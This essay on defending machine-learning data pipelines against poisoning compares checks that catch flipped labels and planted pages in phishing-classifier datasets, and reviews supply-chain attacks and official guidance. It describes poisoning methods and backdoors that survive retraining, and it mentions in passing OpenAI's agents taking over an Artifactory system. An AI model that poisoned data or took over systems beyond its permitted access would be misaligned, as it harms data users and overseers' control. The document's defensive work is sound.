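A website's encryption lets the scraper confirm during the connection that it has reached the right domain. But it leaves no signature on the page for someone else to check later, so nobody can prove what the site served from a stored page alone.

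### Independent captures and recomputed labels

An operator can overcome this limit by getting the same evidence through a route the intruder doesn't control. For example, a second scraper can fetch each page from a different machine and network. If the first scraper has stored a false page, the two captures will differ.

SLSA discusses the same idea for software, where two independent platforms build a program from the same source and compare the results. It warns that platforms running the same software may share a flaw that would let an attacker compromise all of them. Two Crawl4AI servers running the same version would have this weakness even in different countries.

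Suppose an intruder has a 5% chance of compromising each of two scrapers in a year. If the risks are independent, the chance of compromising both is 0.25%. If half of each scraper's risk comes from a program they share, the chance rises to about 2.6%, or about ten times as high. Separate scraping software, passwords and proxies therefore matter more than the number of machines.

The operator should also keep the raw captures in storage that the labelling program can't write to. A separate service stores each new capture, records which machine sent it and when, and never overwrites an existing one. An intruder who compromises a scraper in March can add false captures from March onwards but can't alter those from February. The service itself has to record the machine's identity, because a compromised scraper could report a false one.

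For phishing data, the raw captures should include the feed files as they arrived, because the label usually comes from the feed and a saved page alone won't show it. Feed files are also easier to verify than pages, since two untampered downloads of the same version should match exactly.

The operator can recompute every label by running a trusted copy of the labelling program on the saved pages and feed files, using a clean machine. A separate program then compares the results with the labels in the training set. If the original program copied a feed's verdict, every label should match, so even one difference should be investigated. If a language model assigned the labels, some may vary between runs, and the operator will need to know how often this normally happens.

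"Clean" code is code that no intruder has altered, but it may still contain mistakes. If a bug in the original program reversed every label, a clean copy would reverse them too, and the comparison would show no difference. Only a separately written program or a person would be likely to catch the error.

### Following a flipped record through the checks

One fake bank page from the phishing kit with 500 records was labelled "phishing" in the feed but "benign" in the training set. An intruder in the import program might have written the false label when the record was created, or someone with stolen storage credentials might have changed it a month later.

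A related attack has the same effect on the classifier without flipping a label. An intruder on the scraper's server saves the fake bank page in the record of a legitimate shop. That record is already labelled "benign" because the shop came from a list of popular sites. The table shows which checks would catch each attack.

| Check | False label written at import | Label changed in storage | Phishing page saved as a shop's page |
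|---|---|---|---|
| Hash of the page | No | No | No |
| Hash of the whole record, made when it enters storage | No | Yes | No |
| Signed record of each step | Only if the intruder used an unapproved program or input | Yes, if the record covers the label | Only if the intruder used an unapproved program |
| Content credentials | No | No | No |
| Label recomputed from the saved feed or list | Yes | Yes | No |
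| Second fetch from a separate network | No | No | Yes, if the shop's page is still available |

If an attacker flips a phishing page's label during import or in storage, neither a hash of the page nor a second fetch will detect it, because the page itself hasn't changed. A hash of the whole record detects a flip made in storage, provided the attacker can't also change the original hash. It doesn't detect a flip made during import, because the label was already false when the storage service computed the hash.

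Recomputing the label catches both flips but misses the fake bank page in the shop's record, because the list of popular sites did include the shop. A labelling program that examines the page itself might catch that attack, and the second fetch should too. To cover all three cases, an operator therefore needs to both recompute labels and fetch pages a second time.

If the intruder had also replaced the saved phishing page with a harmless one, a program that labels by content would have labelled it "benign" too. The classifier would then lose one correct example but learn nothing false about the kit, which does much less damage than learning from a wrong example.

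### When honest fetches disagree

The main objection to a second fetch is that phishing pages disappear and often look different to different visitors, so two uncompromised scrapers will often get different results. In the study that fetched from a feed every minute, a third of the phishing sites were unreachable. Suppose an intruder has replaced 500 of the captures in a dataset of 100,000 phishing pages, and a second fetch differs from the original for 30% of the rest. The second fetch would produce about 30,350 mismatches, and the intruder would have caused only about one in 61 of them.

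The objection is strong for phishing pages but much weaker for pages labelled "benign", since legitimate sites usually stay online. False records also do the most harm under the "benign" label. Legitimate pages do change, as the image hashes showed, so the operator shouldn't require an exact match. A program can instead compare a few important features that are less likely to change than details such as prices, including whether the page asks for a password and which company it appears to belong to.

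For phishing pages, the operator can have both scrapers fetch a page at nearly the same time, so that takedowns cause fewer mismatches. Cloaking, in which a site shows different pages to different visitors, is harder to deal with. Scrapers on separate networks are more independent, but a phishing site may serve a fake bank page to one and a harmless page to the other. Putting both on the same network would make their results match more often, but one compromised proxy could then alter both copies.

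The rate at which the two fetches disagree can be useful evidence even when a single disagreement is not. If the second fetch contradicts 30% of all phishing captures but 90% of one machine's captures of sites imitating a particular bank, the operator should examine that machine. The comparison has to allow for ordinary differences between machines, since one may handle a feed with more short-lived sites.

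For general web data, Carlini and colleagues also suggest trusting an image and caption only if the pair appears on many websites. This check works poorly for phishing data, because a phishing kit may put the same fake bank sign-in page on hundreds of unrelated domains, while the real page appears on only one.

None of this affects recomputed labels, because they rely on saved evidence rather than the live page. An operator who can do only one of the two would probably do better to recompute labels.

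### Preventing false writes

Pinning a dependency means fixing the exact version that a program installs. *Hardening Your LLM Dependency Supply Chain*, an article from Mozilla.ai, recommends also recording the package's hash, so that the installer rejects any file with a different hash. LiteLLM says its official container image was not affected by the March attack because it used pinned versions.

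Pinning also delays security fixes. An operator who had pinned Crawl4AI at version 0.8.0 would have avoided malicious new releases but kept the serious flaws that later versions fixed. Somebody has to review and update the pinned versions regularly.

The Mozilla.ai article also recommends getting packages from a private store, such as Artifactory, that offers only approved versions. OpenAI's agents took over its Artifactory system in June, so an operator has to protect the store as carefully as the machines that depend on it.

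The article recommends that package publishers tie each release to a specific automated workflow instead of a stored password or token, which it says "eliminates the attack vector entirely". That is fair for the March attack on LiteLLM but not for the October attack, in which the attacker used the company's own release system. The article also promotes Mozilla.ai's competitor to LiteLLM, which is another reason to treat the claim with caution.

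An operator can limit the damage from a successful break-in by running each scraping job in a fresh, isolated environment with credentials that soon expire. Permissions should also be narrow. In a pipeline that keeps raw captures separate, they might look like this:

| Program | What it can read | What it can write |
|---|---|---|
| Scraper | List of addresses | New raw captures |
| Labelling program | Raw captures and feed files | New labels |
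| Training program | Finished records | Model files |
| Checking program | Captures, feed files and labels | Its own reports |

None of these programs can overwrite or delete old records. An intruder with access to the scraper could still add false captures, but couldn't flip the labels of records from previous years.

According to SLSA, getting permissions right and keeping them right is almost impossible in practice, because people make mistakes and gain access they shouldn't have. SLSA therefore requires signed evidence of how a package was built, in addition to access controls.

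### Finding what a compromised machine wrote

After a break-in, the operator first has to decide which machines and dates to investigate. The period to check may be longer than the time the malicious code was available. The malicious March versions of LiteLLM were available for less than an hour, but LiteLLM warns that anyone who installed or upgraded the package between 10:39 and 16:00 UTC that day may be affected. The same notice includes user-contributed scripts that search build logs for the malicious versions. Their preset period ends at 12:44, so someone who changed only the date would miss installations later that afternoon.

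If each record's provenance lists the machine and software version that produced it, an operator can use one query to find everything that a compromised machine wrote during a given period. The operator then has to trace those records into merged datasets, deduplicated copies and trained models. If an intruder has stolen storage credentials, the search must also cover older records from other machines, because the intruder could have altered them. Storage logs or earlier hashes are more useful for finding those changes than the machine's name.

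The operator should set suspect records aside instead of deleting them, because investigators may need them. Suppose one compromised scraper produced 100,000 of a dataset's million records and falsified 500. Deleting all 100,000 would be safe, but the dataset would lose a tenth of its records. It could also lose most of its examples of a phishing campaign if only that scraper had captured them, and the pages might no longer be online to fetch again.

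If only the labelling program was compromised, the raw captures are still reliable, so the operator can recompute the labels and keep the records. If the scraper was compromised, its captures are suspect too, and the operator can keep only those that match an independent capture.

Cleaning the dataset doesn't change a model already trained on it. Phishing filters usually take little compute to retrain, and many operators retrain them regularly, so a reasonable suspicion of poisoning is enough to justify training a new filter from scratch on the cleaned data. In the meantime, the operator can test the old filter on the affected phishing kits and brands, and return to an earlier version if it fails.

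Deciding whether to retrain is harder for a large language model, because pretraining it again may cost far more than the suspected damage. The developer can compare that cost with the harm the false records might do, multiplied by the chance that the model learned them. If the developer can tell from the training logs when a suspect record was first used, they can restore a copy of the model saved before that point and repeat only the training after it. Further training on clean text is cheaper but less reliable, since some backdoors survived it in experiments by Hu and colleagues. A test that finds no bad behaviour is also weak evidence that the model is clean, unless the developer knows what the intruder wanted it to do.

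### What the official guidance asks for

CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, announced joint guidance on securing AI data on 22 May 2025 in *New Best Practices Guide for Securing AI Data Released*. It wrote the guidance with the NSA, the FBI and security agencies in Australia, New Zealand and the UK. The guidance is for organisations that use AI, particularly government agencies, defence contractors and operators of critical infrastructure.

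The NSA and its partners ask these organisations to record where data came from in a signed database that accepts additions but not changes. Whoever revises the data should sign the revision. Before each training run, the operator should verify the database's certificate, and if the check fails, stop the run and audit the whole database. These checks would detect a label that was altered in storage, but not a false label that an intruder had written and signed.

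The advice on web data depends on how someone collected it:

- **Lists of addresses.** The compiler should publish hashes and fetch the items again from time to time. Downloaders should discard anything that doesn't match.
- **Snapshots of sites that anyone can edit.** The site should randomise the order of the snapshot, or freeze edits long enough for reviewers to check them.
- **General web crawls.** No trusted original exists to hash, so developers should look for agreement between many websites. The agencies advise organisations that can't check the data properly not to use it until better ways of establishing trust exist.

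The guidance also recommends asking suppliers to certify that their data contains no *known* compromised material. A supplier that had never checked its data could honestly sign this, so the certificate is of little use without a description of the supplier's checks.

Some of the advice works better against heavy, careless poisoning than against a targeted attack. The agencies suggest that a sudden, dramatic change in a model's performance is more likely to mean an attack than a gradual one, which more likely reflects ordinary changes in the data. But flipping the labels of one phishing kit barely changes overall accuracy. They also suggest adding clean data to outnumber poisoned examples, which would help against ordinary flipped labels but did little against the triggers that Souly and colleagues tested.

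### How widely anyone uses these checks

Recent accounts suggest that signing is common for software and rare for training data, though they are based more on researchers' impressions than on counts. *Reusing Assurance Evidence in AI Pipelines* (2026) says that Sigstore, a system for signing files and logging the signatures publicly, has made signing routine for open-source software. LiteLLM began signing all its container images after the March attack. Spoczynski and colleagues wrote in early 2025 that more software vendors were adopting SLSA, but that developers were only beginning to use it when fine-tuning models. They add that the tools developers use to log training runs typically produce unsigned records.

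Gan and Ghodsi go further, saying that existing machine-learning systems lack any verification of authenticity. They make this claim to justify their own system and did no survey, so it is probably too broad. Even basic records of where data came from are often incomplete. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) cites the Data Provenance Initiative, which examined widely used text collections and documented problems with their licensing and attribution.

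The clearest counts of datasets with hashes are older and cover only image datasets. Of the ten datasets that Carlini and colleagues first examined, two came with cryptographic hashes of the images. After the researchers contacted the maintainers, six more datasets added hashes, and the most popular download tool gained an option to check them. But three large datasets released after the first version of the paper had no hashes. Hashes also help only if people check them. For each of the two datasets that had hashes from the start, only one of the six most popular download scripts could verify them.
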